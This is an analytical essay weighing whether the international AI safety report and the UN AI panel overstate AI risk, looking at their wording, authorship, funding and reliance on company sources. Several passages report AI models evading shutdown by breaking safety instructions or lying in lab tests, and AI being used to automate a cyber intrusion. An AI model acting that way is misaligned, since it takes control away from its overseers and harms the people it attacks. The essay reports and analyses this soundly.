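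The other change is in how Bengio describes a May 2023 public statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024 he pointed out that the statement doesn't explicitly mention loss of control. In 2025 he dropped this caveat, wrote that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign, and added that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. The new description is probably true, but it makes the statement seem like stronger support for concern about loss of control. The section doesn't mention that Bengio signed the statement himself.

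The UN Panel's account of where AI is heading is open to a similar objection. The Panel writes that the field is advancing towards networks of agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems", and its list of possible trajectories covers the short, medium and long term, ending with "exponential acceleration". It mentions shortages of energy and good data, but the list does not include progress stopping. Bengio was more careful when he spoke to reporters. He told them that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, that he saw no evidence for this, and that companies could nevertheless "hit a wall" within a month. He passed on some company insiders' estimate that self-improving AI was 18 months to two years away, but said he was agnostic.

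### Did the tone change after 2024?

Between 2024 and 2026, the focus of the wording shifted from mainly how bad things could get to the state of the evidence, at least in the parts that most officials read. For example, the 2024 executive summary's heading on risks was that general-purpose AI "can pose severe risks to individual and public safety and wellbeing". The 2025 heading starts with well-established harms, then describes evidence of further risks as "gradually emerging". The 2026 heading is "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing".

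The wording on remedies softened too. The 2024 report says in its heading that no known method provides strong assurances against harm. The 2025 report, in its key findings, calls risk management techniques "nascent, but progress is possible". But the underlying assessment hardly changed, since the 2025 report still finds that no method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs.

One passage of the 2025 report reads almost like a reply to Seoighe. Under the heading "AI does not happen to us", Bengio writes that uncertainty about AI can "evoke fatalism", and that the decisions societies and governments make will determine which path they take. He doesn't say whether Seoighe's dissent prompted this. The 2025 report has no section for differing views, although Seoighe was still on the advisory panel. He may have been satisfied, or he may have decided that one formal complaint was enough.

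His requests on human rights had less effect on the safety report, which by 2026 left such concerns to the UN Panel. The Panel recommends human rights impact assessments throughout the life of an AI system, and cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as the basis for a practical method.

All three editions of the safety report include the possibility that progress will slow, which an alarmist would leave out. In 2024 Bengio reported that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely". In 2026 Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They also describe what leading systems are bad at, such as counting objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors during long tasks. The reports give little space to benefits, but the 2025 edition states that AI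 makes people and organisations more effective most of the time, in most applications.

The wording on cyberattacks is another test, because a writer who exaggerates a danger will usually have to tone it down later. In 2024 Bengio wrote that there was "not yet any substantial evidence" that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. In 2025 he wrote that it could carry out tasks of low and medium complexity. The 2026 edition reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using it in real attacks. The claims grew stronger because there was more to report, and the first turned out to be too cautious, if anything.

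### Overstatement about present harms

Some of the loosest wording in the UN Panel's report is about AI-generated sexual imagery rather than catastrophe. The Panel writes that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are "increasing exponentially", but the only yearly total it gives is for 2025, when the Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 8,000 such images and videos, and one year's total can't show growth. The Panel also says in one place that the vast majority of people targeted in deepfake pornography are women, but in another that women are the targets of 99% of deepfake videos, a category that includes non-pornographic videos, such as fakes of politicians.

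The summary also says that flattering chatbots have been "linked to" several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. The deaths are real, but in the body of the report the Panel describes the chatbots' contribution to them as an allegation made in court cases and other litigation. Someone who read only the summary would think the link was more firmly established than it is.

The summary is less consistent on loss of control. It says that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking", while a later chapter makes the weaker claim that they "remain underdeveloped". But the summary specifies that models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down "in laboratory settings", and the chapter on testing omits that qualification. That chapter says that deception is increasingly common "in practice" and gives lying to avoid shutdown as evidence,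 citing a 2024 survey.

These slips look more like the result of 40 people working in a hurry than an attempt to promote one kind of risk. They are still a reason to check the Panel's chapters before quoting its summary. The safety report, which had a writing team and several rounds of review, is more careful.

### From the report to the headlines

Most people will meet these reports only through press releases and news stories, where the hedges tend to disappear. One claim from the UN Panel's July report shows how this happens:

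1. In its summary, the Panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Three sentences later, as a separate point, it writes that science offers no guarantee that AI agents won't violate instructions.
2. Bengio's line in the press release, that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause "catastrophic harm", joined the two points.
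3. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, presents this as a "startling conclusion" and attributes it to the Panel's report.
4. The headline of the same article turns the missing guarantee into a warning from "UN scientists".

No single step grossly distorts the claim, and even the headline keeps the word "could". But the final claim leaves a different impression from the original. The lack of a guarantee is unremarkable, since nobody can guarantee that a dam won't burst either. The headline doesn't convey that engineers can estimate the odds for a dam, while nobody can yet do so for an AI agent.

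Bengio could have avoided some of the trouble by keeping to the Panel's wording in the press release, as he did at the launch briefing the same day, where he repeated the sentence about catastrophic outcomes almost word for word. Journalists also had a choice of headline, and The Standard's, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, matches the report's contents much better.

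The United Nations' own publicity was more urgent than the Panel's wording. The Panel writes that the window for coordinating global oversight "remains open". UN News' *AI explained*, subtitled "Why the world needs to act now", says the window remains open "but may not stay that way". António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). As a politician, he was entitled to give that advice, but it is not a scientific finding.

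Ressa's remarks are harder to separate from the report, because she co-chairs the Panel. She told reporters they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that forty scientists from very different backgrounds had to agree, so the text moved towards the centre and became "the minimum we all agree on". This is a reasonable account of how committees work, and if it is right, the report is more likely to understate the members' fears than to exaggerate them. But no member has to endorse every point, so the whole report can't be a minimum that everyone accepts. She also said that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to louder ones, which may explain why the publicity was louder than the report.

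The most apocalyptic phrase of the briefing came from a reporter for the news agency AFP, who compared the Panel to the IPCC and asked whether it shouldn't at least warn that some paths could mean "the end of humanity". The co-chairs did not adopt the phrase in their replies. Bengio defended the separation of evidence from policy, and Ressa said that mistakes with AI are not always reversible.

### What does an alarmist report look like?

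A useful comparison is the report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small American company, published in March 2024, two months before the interim safety report. Gladstone warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", and urged the American government to act quickly and decisively. It wanted Congress to outlaw training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and to consider banning the publication of powerful models' inner workings. The State Department did not adopt the report's views.

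Both reports hedge, but they treat extinction too differently for the word "alarmist" to fit both. The Gladstone report says "could, in the worst case", but it presents the threat of extinction as its own assessment and bases a programme of drastic laws on it. The 2025 safety report says that some experts consider extinction possible and others consider it implausible, and a few paragraphs later it lists what researchers don't know.

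Some people who worry about catastrophe make the opposite complaint, that the international reports hedge so much that officials won't notice the danger. Both complaints arise because the hedges are vague. "Could" is equally true of a one-in-three chance and a one-in-a-million chance. "Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely" would accurately describe a field that is evenly split, but also one with a handful of dissenters on either side. Because the wording is compatible with such different numbers, worried readers will assume a large one and sceptical readers a small one.

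The IPCC deals with this by defining its terms with numbers. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Nobody can calculate such figures for loss of control, but the writers could report how many of the experts they consulted hold each view and what range of probabilities those experts give. If they had done so in 2024 and 2025, readers would know whether the change from "low" to "modest" reflected a shift in opinion or only a change in wording.

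## Do the authors come from a narrow safety community?

When Bengio writes that some experts find loss of control likely, readers may wonder which experts he means. Critics suspect that too many of the people behind the reports know each other, depend on the same donors and had made up their minds about the danger before they started writing. A close-knit community of people who worry about advanced AI does exist, but that doesn't show that it wrote the reports. Readers can check whether it did by looking at the published lists of contributors.

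### The community and its money

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the AI safety community grows. They call it an *epistemic community*, meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and trace it to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. The typical recruit they describe is a computer science student who joins a campus group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. They argue that the community combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge, so outsiders need to understand its culture before they can judge its findings.

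Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related argument that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, which freed them from academia's burdens but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues came out a month before the interim safety report, so it can't show who influenced that report or the later ones. They also chose not to examine other communities in depth. AI ethics researchers have their own shared values, favourite conferences and funders, and the study doesn't establish that the safety community is more closed than theirs. But forecasting, one of the four activities, has clearly reached the safety report. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that the team used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific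 scenarios and forecasts.

Much of the community's money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave the field $400 million in 226 grants in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, another funder listed in the *Bulletin*, gave $60 million in 2025.

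The best-known account of what such money can do is Bordelon's (2023) Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had in effect created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Open Philanthropy had also given $15 million that year to RAND, a large think tank, for research on AI and biosecurity. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied choosing fellows for their beliefs. However, a document from August 2022 said the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but expected no particular worldview.

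The article shows that a single donor could place people close to American lawmakers, but it predates the international reports. Bordelon's closest link to them is a passing remark that researchers with ties to effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's work on regulating advanced AI, which is relevant because a British government institute runs the safety report's secretariat. The takeover in Washington didn't last. Two years later, Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" at the Security Council.

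One critic in the article was Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems. She called the network's fixation on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Seven months later she was one of the 16 writers of the interim safety report.

### Counting the writers

The safety report's contributor lists give each writer's employer. The count below includes writers whose employer works mainly on the risks, governance or future of advanced AI, or on extreme risks in general. It covers lead writers, chapter leads and everyone else credited with writing, but not the Chair or his advisers.

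| Organisation | Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRA Center | risks and impacts of AI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Epoch AI | trends in AI capabilities and computing | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Concordia AI | AI safety, especially in China | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | policy for advanced AI | – | 1 | 1 |
| Forethought | the transition to very powerful AI | – | – | 2 |
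| SaferAI | how AI companies manage risk | – | – | 1 |
| Apollo Research | deception by AI models | – | – | 1 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | extreme risks, including AI and pandemics | – | – | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3 of 16** | **6 of 29** | **9 of 33** |
| **Share** | | **19%** | **21%** | **27%** |

Each edition drew most of its writers from universities or academic research institutes, with 10 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 18 in 2026. By this measure, the safety community was a growing minority.

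But it is hard to judge someone's career from their listed employer. In the 2025 list, for example, Ben Garfinkel appears under the University of Oxford, although he was also the director of GovAI. The next table shows how the 2026 figure changes under other counting rules. From the third row onwards, each row adds people to the row above it.

| Rule | Writers in 2026 | Share of 33 |
|---|---|---|
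| Leave out Epoch AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which have wider interests | 7 | 21% |
| Count listed employers, as above | 9 | 27% |
| Add Telic Research | 10 | 30% |
| Add earlier posts at similar organisations | at least 15 | 45% |
| Add university researchers who specialise in AI safety | at least 18 | 55% |

Telic Research is a borderline case. Its one writer, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote a well-known paper on how people might gradually lose influence over a world run by AI. The five with earlier posts are:

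- Stephen Clare, who worked at Founders Pledge, a charity with roots in effective altruism
- Carina Prunkl, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute
- Ben Bucknall and Elizabeth Seger, who did research for GovAI
- Jessica Newman, who worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk

The three university specialists are David Duvenaud, Maksym Andriushchenko and Stephen Casper. These are only well-known cases, so checking all 33 careers would probably reveal more.

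The share therefore ranges from a fifth to more than half, depending on what "belonging to the safety community" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research, though they find that it fits badly with how people in the field talk. By that definition, nearly everybody on the list would count, including Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and prominent sceptic about AI hype.

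Counting people by their employers' funding would be even worse. Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5.5 million in 2016 for a centre led by Stuart Russell, and gave Mila $2.4 million a year later. Counting everyone whose employer had taken such a grant would include Raji, who was at Berkeley by 2025 and is one of the network's fiercest critics. Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Bordelon that it also funds many people who don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. A useful count would cover only writers whose own salary or research money comes from a safety funder. The contributor lists should give this information but don't.

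### Who leads the writing?

The critics' case is strongest for the two lead writers and three chapter leads who ran the 2026 team. By the broadest rule in the table, all five (Clare, Prunkl, Andriushchenko, Bucknall and Malcolm Murray) count as part of the safety community, though only Murray, of SaferAI, has a safety organisation as his listed employer. The earlier editions had similar leadership. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer in 2024 and 2025. Sören Mindermann, who coordinated the science for both editions, had co-written "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with Bengio, its first author. The paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, called for stronger government action.

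So people from the safety community, broadly defined, have led the writing of all three editions, but they aren't a bloc. In 2020 Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in a paper against dividing AI research into near-term and long-term camps, a position close to the one Kasirzadeh holds now. Still, Bengio would answer the charge of narrowness better by appointing one well-known sceptic as a chapter lead than by adding ten as reviewers.

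The writers also come from a narrow range of places. Apart from Concordia AI in Beijing, nearly every institution on the 2026 list is in Europe or North America. Whatever its members think about existential risk, a team of 33 with hardly anyone based in Africa, Latin America or India could miss a good deal about how people there use AI.

Some of the writers also work with the Chair outside the report. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI may damage people's ability to form accurate beliefs. Its 30 authors include Bengio and four of the 2026 report's writers: Casper, Seger, Kasirzadeh and Cameron Jones. Such ties can make it awkward to contradict a Chair. But the paper's subject is the information environment, a long-standing concern of AI ethics researchers, and two of its other authors are psychologists known for their work on misinformation. The paper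 is evidence of safety and ethics researchers working together as much as of a narrow safety community.

### Who left, and who joined?

Sixteen of the 29 writers of 2025 did not write for the 2026 edition, and 20 new people did. Five of the departures match the subjects that the report dropped:

| Writer who left | Known for research on | Subject that lost its section |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Strubell | energy use of language models | environment |
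| Shayne Longpre | where training data comes from | copyright |
| Hoda Heidari | fairness in machine learning | bias |
| Deborah Raji | audits of AI systems, including for bias | bias |
| Chinasa Okolo | AI in developing countries | global AI divide |

Most likely, Bengio narrowed the scope and then needed fewer specialists in those subjects. But the specialists may have left first, leaving fewer people to argue for keeping the sections. The lists don't show which came first, or whether anyone was asked to stay. Either way, the report lost people such as Strubell, who could have made the case for keeping the environment section.

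Newcomers made up for some of this. Kasirzadeh joined the writing group, and Shalaleh Rismani, who applies hazard analysis from safety engineering to the social harms of AI, became one of four core writers, a more senior role. Another newcomer, Usman Gohar of Iowa State University, has published on algorithmic fairness. But five of the 20 newcomers came from organisations in the first table (six if Telic Research is counted), compared with only two of the people who left. The balance therefore shifted towards the safety community, although the report still included people from the other side.

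A few of those who left kept some connection. Theodora Skeadas, who had worked on public testing of AI at Humane Intelligence, and Tobin South of MIT became informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. Heidari joined the UN Panel.

### The advisers are more varied

Senior advisers comment on drafts but don't write them. The 2026 edition had 24, and they disagree with each other about as much as the field does. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang all co-wrote the *Science* paper on extreme risks with Bengio. At least four others are sceptical of some part of the story that frontier AI companies tell:

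- Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* with Kapoor.
- Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years.
- Alondra Nelson co-wrote the *Science* editorial that asked on whose terms AI should be safe.
- Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher at Inria in France, has criticised the field's belief that bigger models are always better.

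These four don't hold one view. Acemoglu, for example, doubts the promised boom but worries a lot about what AI will do to workers. The remaining 16 include a former member of the European Parliament, a human rights lawyer and several engineers, and most are not publicly identified with either camp.

The group has always included people from outside safety research. In 2024 its 26 members included the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund as well as Paul Christiano, a pioneer of research on making AI follow human intentions. Christiano left to work for the American government, and Hinton and Acemoglu joined for the 2025 edition. Narayanan, Nelson and Varoquaux have advised on all three editions.

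The government nominees are even further from the safety community. The UK government published their job titles in July 2025, when 31 of the 33 seats were filled. About 20 of them worked for governments, public agencies or intergovernmental bodies. Seven were at universities or research institutes, and two were company executives, one of them the chief technology officer of Sony. None worked for an organisation in the first table, though Yi Zeng, China's nominee, was concerned enough about catastrophe to sign the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The United States, which later declined to back the 2026 report, still had a nominee that summer, a lawyer from the Department of Commerce.

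The reviews from civil society are less independent than the long list of organisations suggests. Of the 30 listed in 2026, five each employ one of the writers: GovAI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Alan Turing Institute. A writer's colleague can still be a tough critic, and the overlap isn't confined to safety organisations.

### Did anyone listen to the sceptics?

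The formal record gives little evidence of whether the listed sceptics changed the text. Seoighe used the right to have a dissent noted, but the senior advisers did not have that right. If Narayanan or Acemoglu objected in a comment, Bengio could reject it without readers knowing. The 2025 edition states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but not who disagreed about what.

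The interim report's reference list is a better clue. It includes Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?*, Raji's work on auditing, and work by Narayanan, Kapoor and Nelson on the effects of open models. It also includes papers by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna, three of the harshest critics of existential-risk thinking. So the writers had read the other side, but they were selective about what they took from it. The cited papers by Bender, Gebru and Hanna include proposals for documenting the data behind AI models, which people in both camps find useful but which don't address whether talk of existential risk is a distraction.

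Narayanan, Nelson and Varoquaux came back twice, although all three have reputations to protect and could easily have declined. This is also evidence against the charge, but it is weak, since an adviser may stay to limit the damage. Bengio could settle the matter by publishing the advisers' comments with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does with its reviewers' comments. Readers could then see whether the writers gave Narayanan's objections less weight than Russell's.

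### The 40 members of the UN Panel

The UN Panel looks very different from the group that writes the safety report. According to the short biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, Bengio is the only member who runs an organisation devoted to AI safety. Two other biographies mention related work. Qinghua Lu of Australia's national science agency contributes to AI safety efforts, and Maximilian Nickel leads alignment research at Meta.

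Most of the other members are computer scientists, but in many fields. Melahat Bilge Demirköz of Türkiye is a physicist who measures radiation in space. Bilal Mateen of Pakistan trained as a doctor and works on digital health, and Sonia Livingstone of Britain is an expert on children's rights online. The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh wrote a textbook on AI ethics. Four members work for large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce), so big companies are better represented than safety organisations.

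The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, 19 women and 21 men. Grouped by UN region, 15 come from Western Europe and allied countries such as the United States and Australia, 10 from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The panel is a little less global than these nationalities suggest. Of the eight Africans, for example, Adji Bousso Dieng works at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady in Zürich and Rita Orji in Canada.

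Besides Bengio, four members of the UN Panel have worked on the safety report: Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. None of the four is known mainly for warnings about existential risk, so if a narrow community controls the Panel, it does so through Bengio alone.

### Bengio's two chairs

Bengio also has the final say over the safety report. In mid-2024, while chairing it, he warned in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that humanity could "sleepwalk – even race – into a fog" that may hide a catastrophe. He called it an "indisputable fact" that nobody knows how to make a machine with human-level abilities behave as its developers intend. He wrote that many of the reassuring arguments he had heard were intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning behind them. He thought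 it might be worth slowing down, even if that meant finding a cure for cancer a bit later, and he wanted regulation and treaties.

In the same essay he repeatedly cites the safety report as evidence. Anyone may do that, and he also cites it for the range of expert opinion. But he had the final say over a neutral review and is using it to support his own campaign, so sceptics will naturally wonder whether he had the campaign in mind when he edited the review.

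He also runs a non-profit, LawZero, which began work in June 2025, while the team was planning the 2026 edition. It had raised nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). LawZero announced that a later grant from the Gates Foundation took the total above $35 million. The Canadian government also plans to support it, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*.

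LawZero wants to build "Scientist AI", which would answer questions but not act by itself. Evidence that AI agents are dangerous makes this project look more valuable. This gives Bengio a real conflict of interest, even though he isn't pursuing the project for profit. But the 2026 safety report lists LawZero next to his name, and UN Panel members have to disclose their interests.

Bengio didn't come from the safety community. He had worked on neural networks for decades, and he writes that, like most AI researchers, he thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away until it was released. Evidence changed his mind in middle age, which is not how people usually acquire an ideology, though converts can be as partisan as anyone. Colleagues with other interests also chose him as a leader. In March 2026, the UN Panel's 40 members elected him co-chair alongside Ressa, whose main concern is disinformation.

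The third is the difference between his essay and his reports. In the essay he argues for one side, while the safety report treats loss of control as contested. So either he can keep his advocacy out of the reports, or the people around him make him do it. He slipped at least once, since the interim report appeals to the precautionary principle, as he does in the essay.

### Does concern bias the experts, or does expertise make them concerned?

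Sceptics argue that the authors' background distorts the reports, even if nobody is dishonest. On this view, people choose to study catastrophic AI risk because they already believe in it, and their friendships, grants and careers then depend on its being important. They read each other's papers more carefully than those of outsiders, and invite each other when a government needs experts.

Defenders of the assessments reply that the people who know most about a danger are often the most worried about it. Reports on volcanoes rely on volcanologists, and people don't object that most volcanologists think volcanoes are dangerous. Similarly, judging whether a model deceives requires knowing how to test for deception, and most people who know how thought it was worth testing for.

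But the same reply could be used to defend a report on telepathy written by parapsychologists, who also know their subject and mostly believe in it. AI specialists could be worried because they understand the risks or because their field attracts people who already believe in them, so their worry doesn't show which explanation is right. Outsiders' judgements can help. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median answer was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

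However, the institute had also asked whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters thought there was about a 2% chance and the specialists about 9%. It happened in July 2025, so both groups were far too cautious, but the superforecasters were worse. This supports the view that specialists know something about the speed of AI progress that good generalists don't. It is much weaker evidence that they are right about extinction, because a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about what it will do.

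The reports themselves offer another test, since the two stories predict different texts.

| What to check | If the authors' background distorts the text | If their concern comes from knowledge | What the reports contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that events later tested | mostly too alarming | errors in both directions | the 2024 claim about AI and cyberattacks was too cautious |
| Unexplained changes of wording | towards more danger | no clear direction | "low-likelihood" became "modest-likelihood" |
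| Opposing views on loss of control | missing or feeble | stated fairly | stated in the safety report, almost absent from the UN Panel's |
| Groups with fewer safety researchers | calmer text | similar text | the UN Panel has fewest and hedges least |

The first row supports the authors and the second supports the critics, but each rests on a single example. The last two rows matter more, because they are evidence against the claim that the safety community's presence makes reports alarmist. The UN Panel's report involved the fewest safety researchers but contains the unsourced sentence about a growing risk of losing control, while the safety report, which involved many more, sets out the case against the concerns it raises.

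Bengio's influence might explain the UN Panel's wording, because he is the only person from the safety community with a leading role there. But he had more power over the safety report, which is more careful. The two differed most in procedure. The Panel wrote in a hurry, whereas many of the safety report's reviewers would have objected to wording like the Panel's. A committee of 40 people with little expertise in loss of control may also be less able to challenge a co-chair who has a lot. If so, the Panel would have written a more cautious passage with more safety researchers on it, provided that some of them disagreed with Bengio.

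## Do the reports promote AI companies or draw attention away from present harms?

Even a careful report by a balanced team could have effects its writers didn't intend. Critics say that official warnings about dangerous AI advertise the companies that make it, and that talk of catastrophe reduces concern for the harms AI does now. Both are claims about cause and effect, but people usually assert or deny them without testing them.

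### How could a warning advertise a product?

It suits the industry, Salvaggio writes, to have an opponent who keeps warning of the "terrifying transformational power of your latest product line". Applied to the international assessments, the argument goes like this:

1. A company tests its new model and reports that it may have a dangerous ability.
2. An assessment cites the company's report.
3. Officials and investors would discount a company's boast about its own product, but they believe a panel of scientists, so they now treat the ability as established.
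4. The company finds it easier to raise money and win contracts.

The charge that warnings promote AI companies fits some dangers better than others. The ability to find flaws in software is useful to honest customers as well as criminals, so a warning about hacking also advertises the model. A warning that chatbots invent legal precedents doesn't help sell them. A warning about loss of control is also a poor advertisement to customers, who don't want an agent that ignores instructions, but it might impress investors who are betting on very powerful future systems.

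### From a company's tests to the executive summary

The 2026 safety report's passages on biological weapons show the first two steps happening. In May 2025 Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 with a *system card*, a document in which a developer describes its own tests of a model. Anthropic had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous knowledge of biological and other weapons. But it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence, so it released the model with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier ones.

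Bengio and colleagues report all this, together with similar decisions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also cite the system card for the stronger claim that models without safeguards gave people "substantial assistance", compared with the internet alone, in a trial with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. The companies' decisions also appear in the executive summary and on the page of key developments before it.

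The claim loses some context between the chapter and the summary and page of key developments, but it doesn't get any stronger. The summary keeps the crucial hedge that developers "could not exclude" the danger. It omits the earlier trials that found little or no effect, which the chapter mentions but describes as small and soon out of date. The page of key developments mentions "pre-deployment testing" but not that the companies' own tests prompted the safeguards.

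One of the trials that found little effect was OpenAI's. A company that published test results only to make its models look formidable would not have published that one. The case for concern also doesn't rest entirely on company tests. In a study whose authors mostly work outside AI companies, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at answering questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, although answering such questions is easier than doing the laboratory work.

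The section on cyberattacks has a clearer fault, which is that its summary presents a company's claim as fact. In the body of the section, Bengio and colleagues write that "one AI developer reported" an intrusion in which the attacker used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the work. The developer was Anthropic, and its announcement of the intrusion set off LeCun's exchange with a senator about regulatory capture. The box of key points at the start of the section omits the attribution and states that at least one real incident involved partly autonomous hacking. Attribution is also lost in the report's opening pages, where the key developments credit "security analyses by AI companies" for the evidence that state-linked groups use AI in their operations, but the executive summary on the next page states that these groups use AI without giving a source.

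Anthropic may well have described the incident accurately, but the report should have added a few words to tell readers that the only source was the company selling the AI system.

### How much of the report rests on company sources?

Bengio and colleagues make this fairly easy to check by putting an asterisk beside every reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has more than half its authors at such companies. The table shows the number of different references cited in six sections of the 2026 report. These are hand counts and may be off by one or two.

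| Section | References | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capabilities | 88 | 32 | 36% |
| Cyberattacks | 92 | 32 | 35% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 81 | 18 | 22% |
| Loss of control | 81 | 14 | 17% |
| Reliability | 97 | 16 | 16% |
| Labour market | 54 | 3 | 6% |

Of the 590 references that first appear in the chapter on risks, 83 (14%) have an asterisk, so most of the evidence comes from outside the companies. The section on loss of control, the subject that critics consider most speculative, relies on company sources about as much as the section on unreliable products does.

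But a count of references can understate how much the writers rely on one document. They cite the Claude Opus 4 system card eight times in the seven pages on biological and chemical weapons, but the table counts it only once. The asterisk also leaves out research in which company staff are a minority of the authors, and research that companies paid for.

The shares are highest for capabilities and cyberattacks, where a danger is most likely to also be a selling point. A table of trends in cyberattacks cites 14 sources, 11 of them from companies. Several of these companies, such as Check Point and Zscaler, sell protection against the attacks they describe, which is the conflict of interest Huang complained about.

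The pattern of references could also have an innocent explanation. Developers can see what people ask their models to do and security firms can see their customers' networks, while a university can see neither. The references alone can't show which explanation is right, but the writers' treatment of company data is more informative. In the same table of trends, they judge that AI's contribution to the rise in data theft "appears to be limited" and is probably less important than other causes. A writer trying to make the technology sound powerful would have presented the companies' figures without that qualification. One of the most striking numbers in the section, the 77% of software flaws that an AI agent found, comes from a competition run by DARPA, an American military research agency.

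### Why do companies review the drafts?

The organisers excluded private companies from work on the 2024 interim report. A developer gains or loses money depending on how an official report describes its products, and a report that companies had helped to shape would have been easy to dismiss.

The case for consulting AI companies is that they know things nobody else does. Bengio and colleagues write that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model performed in internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public. Company reviewers may be a writer's only way to find out that such a detail is wrong. The 2026 edition therefore lists 18 industry reviewers. Besides the big developers, they include companies with different interests, such as the consultancy Deloitte, the Korean internet company Naver and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan firm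 that works on African languages. A separate list of informal reviewers includes James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

None of the writers lists an AI developer as an employer, and reviewers can't force a change. But the companies' comments are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they only corrected errors or also asked for softer wording about themselves. Critics who expect companies to use the report as advertising should also say which changes they think companies would request, since a company would ask for stronger claims about its models if it wanted to seem powerful, but weaker claims about their dangers if it feared regulation.

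### What an advertisement would leave out

Much of the 2026 report would not help a company sell AI. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI agents of 2025 succeeded only half the time at programming tasks that take a person a little over two hours, and reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 25 minutes. A pop-up advertisement on a website could derail a whole task. AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States, but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. In one study, they gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In another, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19%, though they believed it was speeding them up. AI has improved a lot since then, but a minister reading the report in February 2026 would have seen these results.

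The writers are equally critical of the test scores that companies like to publicise. Like the UN Panel, they warn that models may have memorised the answers, and they add that most developers don't track or disclose this. On multiple-choice tests, models can use shortcuts to find the right answer. When researchers trained models to sound warmer, errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely, but scores on standard tests hardly changed.

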